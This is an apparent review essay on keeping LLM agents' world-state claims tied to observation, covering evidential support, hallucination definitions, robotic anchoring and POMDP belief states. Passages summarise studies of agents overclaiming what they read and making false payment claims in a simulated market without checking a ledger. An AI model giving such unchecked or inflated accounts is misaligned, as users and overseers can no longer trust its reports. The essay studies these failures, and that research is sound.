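# Keeping an AI agent's claims about the world tied to what it has observed

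## World-state claims and what can support them

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model reads a task and picks an action, such as a search, a shell command, a click on a web page, or a movement of a robot's gripper. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks again, until it stops and writes a report for the user. Along the way, the agent makes many statements about its surroundings, such as that the tests pass, the customer has one open order, or the cup is in the cupboard. Often the agent hasn't observed what it states, but acts on the statement anyway.

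### What the agent sees and what it has to assume

In the most common design, the agent keeps little besides a transcript and has no separate list of current facts. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program appends every action and result to one history, from which the model has to work out the current state of the world before each step.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) divides one turn of the loop into smaller steps. The agent forms a plan from its current picture of its surroundings and turns the plan into an action, usually a tool call. The environment may or may not change. The agent then perceives part of the resulting state, stores what it did and saw, and updates its picture. Things can go wrong between the action and the perception. In the paper's example, a "turn off lights" command works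 nine times in ten, but the tenth time a slow network or a system error leaves the lights on. An agent that sends the command without checking the result has evidence that it sent the command, but only expects that the lights are off.

An agent never sees the whole state of its surroundings at once, a condition called partial observability. A robot sees what is in front of its camera, a coding agent sees the lines it printed, and a customer-service agent sees the rows its query returned. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) adds two limits: a model can read only so much text at a time, and access restrictions may keep it from seeing some records.

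An agent that confined itself to its latest observation would be useless. To fetch a cup it must go on treating the cupboard as being there while it faces the sink. So it has to hold beliefs that outrun what it currently sees. "Belief" here means whatever the agent's next steps take for granted, and implies nothing about an inner life. (Robotics has a formal counterpart, the belief state, a probability distribution over the ways the world might be.)

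A world-state claim is a statement by an agent, in a report or in its reasoning, about the current state of its surroundings. "The cup is in the cupboard" is a world-state claim, whereas "I will look in the cupboard" is a plan and "cups usually go in cupboards" is a generalisation. An action can also presuppose a claim that the agent never states, such as that a button exists. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

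### What a claim can rest on

A household robot's claim that "the cup is in the cupboard" can rest on any of five kinds of support, and the user reads the same sentence in each case. The robot may be observing the cup through the open door, or it may remember seeing the cup there before it turned away. It may be relying on the expected effect of its own action, if it commanded its arm to put the cup there but never looked at the outcome. It may be repeating a report from somebody else. Or it may have only a default assumption from training, because cups are mostly kept in cupboards in the text that trained the model.

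These kinds of support differ in strength. A memory of where the cup was stays reliable as long as nothing is likely to have moved it. An expected effect is as reliable as the action meant to produce it, and a report is as reliable as its source. A default can be a decent reason to say that something is probably true, but a bad reason to state it as fact. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), a study of agents in text-based games, gives a true statement only partial credit if the agent labels it "certain" when the evidence made it merely probable.

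Some measurements roughly follow these distinctions. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about small simulated worlds, using a program that has every correct answer. GPT-5.5, a strong model of spring 2026, erred on 0.4% of questions about values in plain view, 5.9% of those that required tracking earlier observations, and 25.3% of those that required predicting the effects of an event or action. Part of that last increase surely reflects how hard it is to simulate fire and flooding, so it is not a clean measure of how badly models handle expected effects. On logs from real terminal sessions, the same model did well on cause and effect but erred on 23.1% of questions where the right answer was "cannot determine".

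Default assumptions are harder to catch because they are so often right. They can show up in references. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes an audit of one literature-review session in which an agent cited 21 document identifiers, 7 of which had never appeared in its search results. Some of these had formatting damage typical of recall from training. One session is only anecdotal evidence, but the audit's method of looking for the observation behind each item in the output is sound.

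An agent's transcript does not always show which tool results are observations of the world. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, point out that common agent software records everything a tool returns as an observation. A database query returns information about the world, but a "risk assessor" tool that merely passes the question to a second language model returns that model's opinion. Its verdict of "high risk" then looks exactly like a sensor reading in the history.

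### True and supported come apart

A supported claim is one that the agent's observations give good reason to believe. Whether it is true is a separate matter, as the robot's report shows:

| What the robot has to go on | The cup is in the cupboard | The cup is somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| It saw the cup there two minutes ago | Supported and true: nobody has touched the cup | Supported and false: someone took the cup while the robot faced the sink |
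| It has never opened this cupboard | Unsupported and true: a lucky guess | Unsupported and false: the cup is in the dishwasher |

In the bottom row, the robot has the same history and says the same sentence in both cells, and only the cup's location differs. Whatever led the robot to say it will do so again in the next kitchen, where the cup may be in the dishwasher, so a test that marks down only the false cell is partly measuring where people keep their cups. By saying "The cup is in the cupboard", the robot also encourages the user to stop looking, which it had no grounds to do in either case. Philosophers have long made the same distinction between a belief that happens to be true and knowledge, which on the classical account also requires justification.

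*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines when evidence supports a claim. Let E be the set of all states of the world that could have produced what the agent observed. The evidence settles a claim that holds in every state in E and refutes a claim that holds in none. Any other claim is open. This classification doesn't depend on which state is the actual one, so a correct guess is still open if it would be false in another state in E.

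Their experiment contains many such guesses. In one task, the user wants Sophia Silva's flight cancelled, and the agent's search shows one reservation and a count of two matches. Across 16 such tasks, 36 agents built on earlier models acted on the record shown in 54% of runs, compared with 80% when only one record existed. Some of those actions would have been on the record the user meant, but the agents had no reason to think so.

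The exact definition requires more than ordinary good reason for a claim, though. The actual state always belongs to E, so a settled claim can never be false. Even the robot that saw the cup two minutes ago has an open claim, because everything it saw is consistent with someone having moved the cup since. An agent that held every belief to this standard could hardly do something as simple as crossing a kitchen. Zhao and colleagues want the standard for actions such as deleting a folder or cancelling a booking, where it seems right. They also let the agent ask the user, or disclose the doubt while there is still time to undo the action.

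Under the looser standard, a claim can be supported and still be false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and who makes a wrong offside call because this time they were mistaken. It describes the referee as "honest, but not truthful". Software agents can make the same kind of error when a tool misleads them. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer to a retail benchmark, with the same name and zip code as the requester. The benchmark's lookup returns only the first match and doesn't indicate that there could be another. When the stranger came first in the database, 13 earlier agents changed the stranger's account or used the stranger's payment method in about a quarter of conversations. When the requester came first, they never did. It is arguable whether the agents lacked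 support, since a single result looks like a complete list. Telling them to stick to what they had observed would have done little good, because they were already doing so. The remedy that worked was to change the lookup so that it withheld every account until the user gave a matching street address. Task completion stayed at the level it had reached with a single customer.

### Ignorance and lying

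A model that names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature (it was Jon Fosse) has got a general fact wrong. Anyone can check that fact against a public record, and better training could remove the error. But training cannot teach a model whether a particular cup is in a particular cupboard today. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divide model errors into factuality errors, which conflict with world knowledge, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text the model was given. World-state claims involve both categories, because their truth depends on the world but the support for them has to come from the transcript.

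The other is lying. According to Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, philosophers widely accept that a liar asserts something he or she disbelieves. Bernard Williams's stricter definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, adds that the liar intends to deceive the hearer about it. A robot that guesses at the cupboard need not disbelieve its guess, so it need not be lying. Intent is also very hard to establish from outside, whereas support leaves evidence that others can check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses such evidence to compare what an agent reports having read with the files its tool calls opened, without inferring motive.

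An agent's trace can show that it had the means to check a false claim without showing why it made the claim. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines 137 false claims about payments in a simulated market. The agents could have checked every claim against a ledger, and in 73% of cases the agent had read the ledger within the preceding simulated day. The false claims could reflect deceit or carelessness, but either way the agents did not treat checking as a necessary step before making a claim.

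### Two definitions of agent hallucination

Most of the literature calls these failures "hallucination", a word whose meaning has changed. Liu and colleagues recount in their history of the term that summarisation research counted a passage as hallucinated if the source document did not support it, even if it was correct. Their own definition counts only false claims, so an unsupported guess that happens to be right is not a hallucination.

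*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history, or what the agent currently observes. The last two categories come close to the idea of support, since they compare the agent with its own evidence. The first does not, because an agent can overstep its instructions even with a perfect picture of the world. The definition also excludes unsupported claims that happen to be true, because it classes hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. The benchmark's scoring handles these claims better. In one test, a colleague asks the agent how long some piece of work will take, and the agent answers "1-2 weeks" with nothing to base it on. The answer counts as hallucinated whether or not the work takes two weeks. However, the scheme does not distinguish observations by their source. It counts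 both a colleague's message and the state of the screen as "observation", though the message is a report.

The survey by Lin and colleagues instead sorts agent hallucinations into five types by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication. It defines them as "fictitious or erroneous operations" driven by overconfident behaviour. This classification helps an engineer find which component to repair, but it takes little account of the agent's evidence. A robot whose camera lens distorts the scene has a perception hallucination even if it had good reason to trust the camera, while a correct guess about the cupboard may not count as a hallucination because it isn't "erroneous". The memorisation type comes closest to addressing evidence, since it covers agents that rely on stored content without validating it.

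A later scheme, from *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), does focus on evidence. It requires everything an agent thinks or does at a given step to be contained in, or follow from, its observations so far, its task and its role. This excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes the belief that the lights are off after a switch-off command that works nine times in ten, so the requirement needs to allow for degrees of support. The requirement is not easy to apply either. When a language model and human reviewers judged the same 225 records of industrial maintenance agents, their agreement was 0.456, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

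### From claim to action

A user can ignore a bad answer in a chat, but a bad action changes the environment, as *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) observes, and may be hard to reverse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated company has to message several employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it needs to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, which requires clicking a button and then typing his name. The agent combines both steps into one malformed click. The page does not change, and the next observation still shows Mike's conversation, but the agent acts as though Mark's were open and sends Mark's password to Mike.

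The message would have been the correct next step if Mark's conversation had been open. The agent's claim that it was open rested on what it expected a click to do, even though contrary evidence was in view. An agent can plan flawlessly from a false premise, which is why such errors are hard to spot in the step where they do the damage. On test cases with this kind of failed transition, models from 2024 and 2025 produced a hallucinated action between 21% and 56% of the time, according to a judging model that agreed with people on about three quarters of a sample.

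Some evidence suggests that the belief drives the action. Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which agents in a simulated household had ignored what they had just observed, and added a description of the true state to each transcript. The agents' success rate rose markedly. The added text may also have helped by repeating the key fact where the model was more likely to use it, but either way the agents could do the task once they had the correct facts.

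A single lookup may often be enough to keep agents from acting on the wrong record. In the reservation experiment, an agent could find the second record with one search call. Runs in which an earlier agent opened it rarely ended in a cancellation or other irreversible act, while about three quarters of the remaining runs did. Zhao and colleagues caution that the agents chose whether to look, so this comparison does not prove that looking prevented those acts. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models opened the second record every time and never acted on the first. In the retail test, where the lookup did not return a count to follow up, the two newest models tested still wrote to the stranger's account in about one conversation in five.

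## Anchoring names to perceived objects

An agent that cancels the wrong reservation may have read the record correctly but misidentified which reservation the user meant. Robots make the same kind of mistake with objects such as cups and boxes, and the task of avoiding it is called anchoring in robotics. *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2000) defined anchoring as linking symbols to the percepts that come from the same physical objects, and keeping those links correct over time. A symbol here is a name that the robot's planning software uses, such as "cup-22". A percept is a set of measurements that the robot takes to come from one object, such as a patch of the camera image with its colour, size and position. The planner can decide to fetch cup-22 without knowing where it is, but the arm needs that cup's coordinates to reach it.

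Anchoring is a small part of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad stated in 1990. He asked how a system that manipulates symbols by formal rules can connect them to the things they stand for. The grounding problem covers general words such as "blue" and "difficult", whereas anchoring, according to Coradeschi and Loutfi's *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, concerns only particular physical objects. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get round the grounding problem because they work on text whose human authors had already connected its words to the world. Even if that is right, it doesn't help with anchoring, because the training text may give a model the meaning of "cup" but doesn't connect "cup-22" to the cup now by the sink.

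Pattern recognition is not enough to anchor a name either. A program that labels part of an image "cup" may put the same label on a different cup a minute later. *Identifying Perceptually Indistinguishable Objects* (Santore and Shapiro, 2004) separates recognition, which decides what kind of thing an object is, from identification, which decides which individual it is. Anchoring requires identification that still works when the sensor readings change. This requirement is still current. *WorldFoundry* (2026), which sets out the capabilities that AI world models need, distinguishes perception from a persistent state that tracks each entity's identity while the entity is hidden or seen from a new angle.

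### What an anchor contains

The framework that Coradeschi and Loutfi describe has three parts:

- A symbol system, with individual symbols X = {x₁, x₂, …}, such as cup-22, and predicate symbols P = {p₁, p₂, …}, such as "green".
- A perceptual system, with percepts Π = {π₁, π₂, …} and attributes Φ = {φ₁, φ₂, …}. An attribute is a measurable property such as hue, and each attribute φᵢ takes values in a domain Dᵢ.
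- A predicate grounding relation g ⊆ P × Φ × D, which states which measured values fit which predicates. If g contains (green, hue, 120°), then a percept with a hue of 120° counts as green.

An anchor α links a symbol, a percept and a signature for one object. The signature is the best current estimate of the object's observable properties, and it can include properties that the latest percept lacks, such as a smell that the robot recorded an hour ago. The anchor depends on time because the sensors keep producing new percepts, so α(t) denotes the symbol, percept and signature at time t.

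One robot in the review gave its anchors for garbage cans names like "Gar-34", taken from the percept that first prompted each anchor. A printout of its memory shows the anchor Gar-34 pointing to a percept called Gar-35, because the robot had looked again and replaced the percept without renaming the anchor.

### Creating, finding, tracking and removing anchors

*Acquire* makes a new anchor when a percept matches none of the existing ones. The robot gives the anchor an arbitrary name and adds the object to the planner's model of the world. Designers have to restrict which percepts can trigger *Acquire*, or the robot would create anchors for every patch of wall.

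*Find* works in the other direction, starting with a symbol and a description from the planner or a user. It searches the existing anchors and then the current percepts for anything that fits. A match is complete if the robot has observed every property in the description, and partial if everything observed fits but some property remains unobserved. *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2001) added partial matches to the framework. Suppose the planner wants a red gas bottle with a mark on it, and the robot sees a red gas bottle with no visible mark. The mark could be on the far side. In *Have another look* (Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues), a robot in this position planned a route around the bottle and stopped when it found the mark.

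Several complete matches are harmless if the request was for *a* green bottle, since any of them will do. If the request was for *the* green bottle that the robot saw earlier, Broxvall and colleagues say that looking further cannot help, because every candidate already fits the whole description, so the robot needs a more precise one.

*Track* runs at every perceptual cycle. It decides whether a new percept belongs to an existing anchor and, if so, updates the anchor. The anchor also persists while the object is out of view. (The 2000 definition had a separate function, *reacquire*, for objects that come back into view.)

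Removal is the least settled operation. A robot may need to delete an anchor because the object has left the building or because the anchor came from a sensor glitch, but a robot that deletes too readily forgets every object it can't currently see. Coradeschi and Loutfi give each anchor a "life" value that falls when the robot expects a percept of the object and gets none, and the robot deletes the anchor when the value runs out. A can in another corridor loses no life because the robot doesn't expect to see it, but a can hidden behind a person loses life as a stolen can would, unless the robot can work out that something is blocking its view. Coradeschi and Loutfi call this a simple solution and say that the right moment for deletion is unclear even in principle.

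### The robot in the corridor

*Maintaining Coherent Perceptual Information Using Anchoring* (Loutfi, Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2005) reports a test of such a system on a mobile robot, and Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a run in four scenes. The robot patrols corridors looking for garbage cans. It has a camera and an electronic nose, and it has to drive up to a can to smell it.

In the first scene, the robot sees two cans and creates the anchors Gar-1 and Gar-2. It then inspects both cans and stores their smells. Somebody adds a third can while the robot is still on patrol. The robot links Gar-1 to a new percept, Gar-27, and creates the anchor Gar-3 for the new can. In the third scene, it drives up to the new can and stores its smell. Somebody later takes that can away, and the life of its anchor falls as the expected percept repeatedly fails to appear. By the last scene, the anchor is gone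 and *find* can no longer retrieve the can's properties.

Smell is a good test of this because the robot cannot check it from a distance. When the robot links Gar-1 to percept Gar-27, it can report what that can smells of without going near it. The report depends on the remembered smell and on the judgement that the can now in view is the one the robot sniffed before. If that judgement is wrong, the robot is reporting the smell of a different can, even if it remembers that smell accurately.

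### Two identical cans change places

Suppose two cans look exactly alike. Gar-1 stands on the left and smells of ethanol, while Gar-2 stands on the right and has no smell. Someone swaps them while the robot is in another corridor. When the robot returns, the can on the left matches Gar-1 in shape, colour, size and position, so *track* links it to Gar-1 and the robot reports that the left can smells of ethanol. The report is false, but there is no sign of the error in the robot's data. Both expected percepts have appeared, so neither anchor loses life.

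How well the robot's report is supported depends on who could have been in the corridor. Santore and Shapiro had people walk through virtual rooms containing identical glasses and identical robots, and talk aloud as they counted or followed them. People found identification easy when they could see both objects at once, when an object looked unique, when it could not move, or when they had watched it throughout. For things like glasses, which stay put unless someone moves them, they relied on location. One participant justified this by saying "there was nobody else in there". By that standard, the robot's claim has good support in a locked corridor at night but little in a busy one, where the robot should say that it can't tell.

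Santore and Shapiro allow for that answer. Their procedure for comparing two sightings can return "unknown" as well as "same" and "different", for instance when the agent does not know how fast the object travels. (Their published pseudocode has no branch for a stationary object that somebody nearby could have moved, though "unknown" is the obvious thing for it to return.)

Broxvall and colleagues ran something close to this test with two identical gas bottles. Their robot anchored one, left the room and came back. By then its estimate of its own position had drifted so far that it couldn't tell which bottle was which, so it planned an action to fix its position and then approached the right one. That worked because nobody had touched the bottles. If someone had swapped them, fixing its position would have made things worse, because the wrong bottle would then have matched completely and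 the robot would have had no reason to doubt it. The robot also recovered in trials where the bottles were moved while it was away, but in those trials one bottle had a mark.

Asking the user only partly solves the problem. When a user asks for a green can and two are in view, the system that Coradeschi and Loutfi describe asks whether the user means the one to the left of a red ball or the one to the right. From the answer, the robot learns which can the user wants now, but not which can smelled of ethanol this morning. To determine that, the robot has to sniff the cans again, or each can needs a radio tag with its own number.

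### Wrong merges, wrong splits and names without percepts

A robot makes a wrong merge when it mistakes two cans for one, and a wrong split when it mistakes one can for two. *Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture* (Mininger and Laird, 2019) divides anchoring errors into five types and gives an agent a repair for each. Tracking software maintains one set of anchors from the camera, and the agent maintains a second set as its beliefs, which it uses for planning. When the two sets differ, the agent works out why before it changes its beliefs.

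| Error | What has gone wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| False anchor | Sensor noise has produced an anchor for nothing | Wait one second before accepting a new object |
| Missing anchor | A known object has no anchor in the latest input | Keep believing in it if something blocks the view or it lies outside the camera's field |
| Misidentified anchor | A known object has come back under a new name | Restore the old name if the new object overlaps the old one's volume by more than half and no properties conflict |
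| Merged anchor | One anchor covers several objects, such as stacked blocks of one colour | Keep the missing object if its remembered volume lies within the merged one |
| Fragmented anchor | One object has several anchors | Merge the pieces that lie within a known object's volume |

The repairs assume that objects don't vanish and that two of them can't occupy the same space. The second assumption fails for containers. A milk carton in a refrigerator lies within the refrigerator's volume, so the agent would merge them if it didn't know that refrigerators hold things.

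To test the repairs, Mininger and Laird gave a robot arm tasks such as finding the lightest of six foam blocks by weighing each one on a scale. They then had the arm make five random moves and repeated the request. An agent that had kept track of every block needed only one move, while one that had lost track had to weigh blocks again. An agent that relied on the tracker alone failed even when each block had its own bin, because the arm hid the block it was carrying and the stored weight was lost. Giving the tracker each block's new location after a move solved the problem in this easy setting, but the agent still had great difficulty when it had to stack blocks. Adding a rule for hidden objects let it finish in all four settings, and with all the repairs it did well in each. The results are averages of only four runs, with thresholds set by hand, but the differences were large.

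None of this solves the problem of the swapped cans. Mininger and Laird acknowledge that their agent cannot detect when the tracker has swapped the names of two objects. Following its rules, the agent would accept that both objects had moved.

Their tracker commits to one matching at every step. Multiple-hypothesis anchoring, which Elfring and colleagues developed in 2013, keeps several rival matchings and uses later percepts to choose between them, by the same Bayesian updating that underlies belief states. With the cans, it could keep both "still in place" and "swapped" as possibilities until the next sniff, provided the designer had given swaps some probability. *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019) combines a matching rule learned from human-labelled examples with a probabilistic tracker for hidden objects. However, such methods usually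 assume that the camera software has separated the objects correctly, as Mininger and Laird point out, so merged or fragmented percepts can still cause errors.

The more recent *SAILOR* (González-Santamarta, Rodríguez-Lera and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to match new percepts to existing anchors. An object detector picks out the objects, and the network scores every possible percept-anchor pair between 0 and 1 by comparing their categories, images, positions, sizes and times. An assignment algorithm then chooses the best one-to-one pairing. If a chosen pair scores above 0.5, the percept updates the anchor. Every other percept gets a new anchor.

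The network's accuracy was at least 96.7% in every test, but this is misleading because most pairs consist of two different objects. After training on indoor scenes, the network reached 98.9% on street scenes while missing 588 of 1,789 true matches and making no false ones. On a robot, each miss could create a second record for a known object, without the smell or weight stored in the first. A network trained on street scenes and tested indoors missed 3,152 true matches and accepted 702 false ones. These scores are for isolated pairs, so they don't show how often a working robot would go wrong. Raising the threshold for a match would reduce wrong merges but increase wrong splits. That is usually better for an agent about to act, because a split mostly just means taking another measurement, whereas a merge gives the agent false information about the object in front of it.

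Sometimes an agent needs a name for an object it hasn't perceived. When told to fetch a stapler, Mininger and Laird's agent creates an anchor with no position, plans a search, and attaches the anchor to a real stapler when it sees one. This is safe as long as the agent treats the anchor as something to look for, which language models often fail to do.

### Language models that plan with absent objects

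*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models do when a household task doesn't match its setting. Each model received an instruction and a text list of the objects in the scene with their possible states, and had to write a formal goal, such as book 1 being on shelf 1. The study used 2,574 prompts from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and 12 models from 2024 and 2025. It altered ordinary prompts in four ways: adding an absent object to the instruction, deleting a needed object from the scene, replacing object names with synonyms, or swapping in an unrelated scene with nothing the task required.

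The table gives results for five of the models in VirtualHome. Each figure is the percentage of checked non-existent objects that appeared in the model's output.

| Model | Absent object added to task | Needed object deleted | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 45.5 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 60.9 |
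| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0 | 46.7 | 21.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 72.7 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 70.7 |

Rates were much lower in BEHAVIOR, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash named no absent objects in the unrelated scenes. BEHAVIOR's instructions mostly describe direct pick-and-place actions, while VirtualHome has tasks like writing an email, where the model must work out that it needs a computer and a keyboard. Reasoning before answering did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash in VirtualHome's unrelated scenes, where it named 61.9% of the absent objects with reasoning on and 47.1% with it off.

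The models also made up identifiers. When asked to put "the books" into a carton in a scene with no books, one model produced "book.n.01_1" and "book.n.01_2", in the same format as the real entries. The *find* operation could not have done this, because it returns an anchor only if some anchor or percept fits. A language model writes identifiers as text, and their format doesn't show whether they refer to objects in the scene.

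Some of the errors counted in the study are debatable. A model told not to bump into a printer wrote a goal of not touching the printer, which counted as a hallucination because the scene list had no printer. But the user had implied there was one, and the list might have been incomplete. Calling a pail a "bucket" is a different kind of failure from inventing a washing machine, though software that looks objects up by exact name would reject both. The unrelated scenes are the clearest evidence, since the right response there was to produce no plan.

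In VirtualHome's unrelated scenes, three smaller models at first named 66% to 71% of the absent objects. After feedback that listed which objects they had wrongly named as present, they still named 25% to 42%. A program could reject any goal whose identifiers are not in the scene list, which would be more reliable for invented names than prompting the model again. But it would not catch bad substitutions. When one model was told to turn on a washing machine in a scene that had none, it turned on the shower. Another model's output stated that there was no cat to pick up and stroke, and its plan was to pick up some clothes instead. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that avoiding absent objects does not guarantee a correct plan.

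### Files, accounts and page elements

The theory of anchoring covers physical objects, so extending it to software is an analogy. It fits some cases better than others.

For a coding agent, the path "config.yaml" can serve as the symbol, the text the agent printed as the percept, and the remembered contents as the signature. The path also corresponds to the can's position. Another process can put a different file at the same path, and an agent that relies on the path alone will apply its old beliefs to the new file. Comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) shows whether the contents have changed, which is more than a robot can learn by looking at a can. Checksums can't distinguish the original file from an exact copy, but for most tasks that doesn't matter.

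An account identifier works more like a radio tag. The database ensures that no two accounts share an identifier, so an agent with the right one is unlikely to confuse two customers. (A phone number is less reliable, because the phone company can reassign it.) Mistakes are more likely when the agent uses *find* to get from the user's description to the identifier. The retail lookup described earlier failed at this step, because it had two complete matches and returned only one.

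Elements of a web page come closest to the robot's situation, because the page can change while the agent works. Many browser tools renumber the buttons each time they read the page, so "button 14" may be "Save" on one reading and "Delete" on the next. The agent has to identify the button again by its label and surroundings before each click. If every row in a list of orders has an identical "Edit" button, the agent can distinguish the buttons only by their rows, and re-sorting the list has the same effect as swapping the cans.

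## Belief states for what cannot be seen

Anchoring fixes which cup a name refers to, but an anchor normally holds only one position for it. If the cup could be in any of three closed drawers, the robot needs to keep all three possibilities and update the probability of each as it acts and looks. Operations researchers developed the standard way to do this, the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), from the 1960s on. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected it to artificial intelligence.

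A POMDP is a model of an agent's world with these parts:

- S, the set of states. Each state is one complete way the world could be.
- A, the actions the agent can take, and Ω, the observations it can receive.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′.
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.

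A belief state b assigns each state s a probability b(s), and the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a claim is the total for all the states in which the claim is true, so it measures how well the agent's evidence supports the claim. The set E in Zhao and colleagues' definition of evidence corresponds to the states with a probability above zero. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic, meaning that if the agent has computed it properly, nothing else in the agent's past would add information about the current state. A belief state can also represent uncertainty that an average would hide. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, which averaging would place between the fifth and sixth floors.

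### Prediction and correction

After each action a and observation o, the agent computes its new belief state b′ in two steps:

- Prediction: p(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)
- Correction: b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · p(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

In the prediction step, the agent estimates how likely each state is after its action, before taking the new observation into account. In the correction step, it multiplies each state's probability by the chance of getting that observation in that state, then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

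Suppose the cup is equally likely to be in any of the three drawers, and a look into the right drawer finds it 80% of the time. The robot never mistakes anything else for the cup. It looks into drawer 1 and sees no cup. Looking moves nothing, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the correction goes like this:

| Drawer | Before the look | Chance of seeing no cup if it is here | Product | After the look |
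|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.2 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 1 | 33.3% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 1 | 33.3% | 45.5% |

The products add up to 73.3%, and dividing each of them by that total gives the last column.

Suppose the robot now tips the contents of drawer 2 into drawer 3, an action that works nine times in ten and otherwise moves nothing. The prediction step changes the probabilities to 9%, 5% and 86%. The robot still hasn't seen the cup, and its 86% for drawer 3 is based on one failed look and the expected effect of its action. If it then looks into drawer 3 and doesn't see the cup, the probability for that drawer falls to 56%, but drawer 3 is still the best place to search.

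An agent can learn a lot this way even when it doesn't see what it is looking for. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands in a row of four squares, numbered from west to east. The third is the goal, and the robot can't tell the other three apart by looking. It starts out equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. When it tries to move east, it has a 90% chance of going east and a 10% chance of going west, except that a wall at each end keeps it in the row. If it tries twice and doesn't see the goal either time, it can be 74% sure that it is in square 4.

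### What a single best guess leaves out

A robot that stores only its best guess loses track of where it has already looked. Suppose it skips the tipping and looks into drawer 1 and then drawer 2, finding nothing in either. A belief state would now give drawers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 14%, 14% and 71%. This robot has just given up on "drawer 2", and nothing in its memory favours drawer 3 over going back to drawer 1, even though a look into drawer 3 would find the cup 57% of the time and a look into drawer 1 only 11%.

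A best guess also doesn't show whether it is good enough to act on. In a standard test problem, a tiger sits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Acting on the best guess after one reading loses 6.5 points on average. After two readings that agree, the same guess is right 97% of the time, and acting on it gains 6.7 points on average. An agent that has stored only "the tiger is on the left" can't tell these cases apart, though it should listen again in the first and open the right-hand door in the second.

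POMDP theory treats listening or asking the user like any other action. Such an action is worth taking when the resulting change in belief would improve the agent's choice enough to outweigh the action's drawbacks.

### Does a language model need a separate belief module?

An LLM agent usually keeps neither a best guess nor a probability distribution, only its transcript. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, blame this for agents that commit themselves too early and behave erratically as their transcripts grow. Their argument has four premises:

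1. To act as well as possible under partial observability, an agent needs nothing from its past except the belief state.
2. An LLM agent acts on the text of its transcript.
3. Two transcripts that justify the same belief state can differ in wording and order, and the model will generally respond to them differently.
4. The model carries no probability distribution from one step to the next, so at each step it has to work out the belief state again from the text, which it does unreliably.

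They infer that the agent's actions don't depend on the belief state alone, so the guarantees of POMDP theory don't apply to the agent. To fix this, they use a separate program, the Belief-State Engine, to compute the belief state by the formula above. The language model receives the resulting probabilities and never the transcript.

The obvious objection is that the belief state is computed from the history, so a complete history cannot contain less information. Chattopadhayay and Halder accept this, but they still say the agent lacks "a sufficient statistic of history". That is accurate only if the transcript has lost something, for instance because the program cut off its beginning to make the rest fit. An intact transcript contains more than enough information, so the argument then depends on the fourth premise, that models are bad at computing the belief state from it.

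How bad they are depends on the model and the task. Any current model can do the drawer calculation when asked, but it is less clear that it would do so unprompted, two hundred steps into a job, with the failed searches scattered through the transcript. The household agents that ignored what they had just observed, a failure known as belief inertia, are some evidence for the premise. The third premise adds less than it seems to, because a model loses nothing by choosing differently between two equally good drawers.

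The paper's formal part sets out four conditions, or axioms, for an agent's internal state:

- The agent can update the state from the last action and observation, without rereading its history.
- Whenever two histories lead to the same internal state, they imply the same probabilities for the hidden state of the world and for the next observation.
- The internal state is a probability distribution over the states of the world.
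- The agent's choice of action depends on its history only through this internal state.

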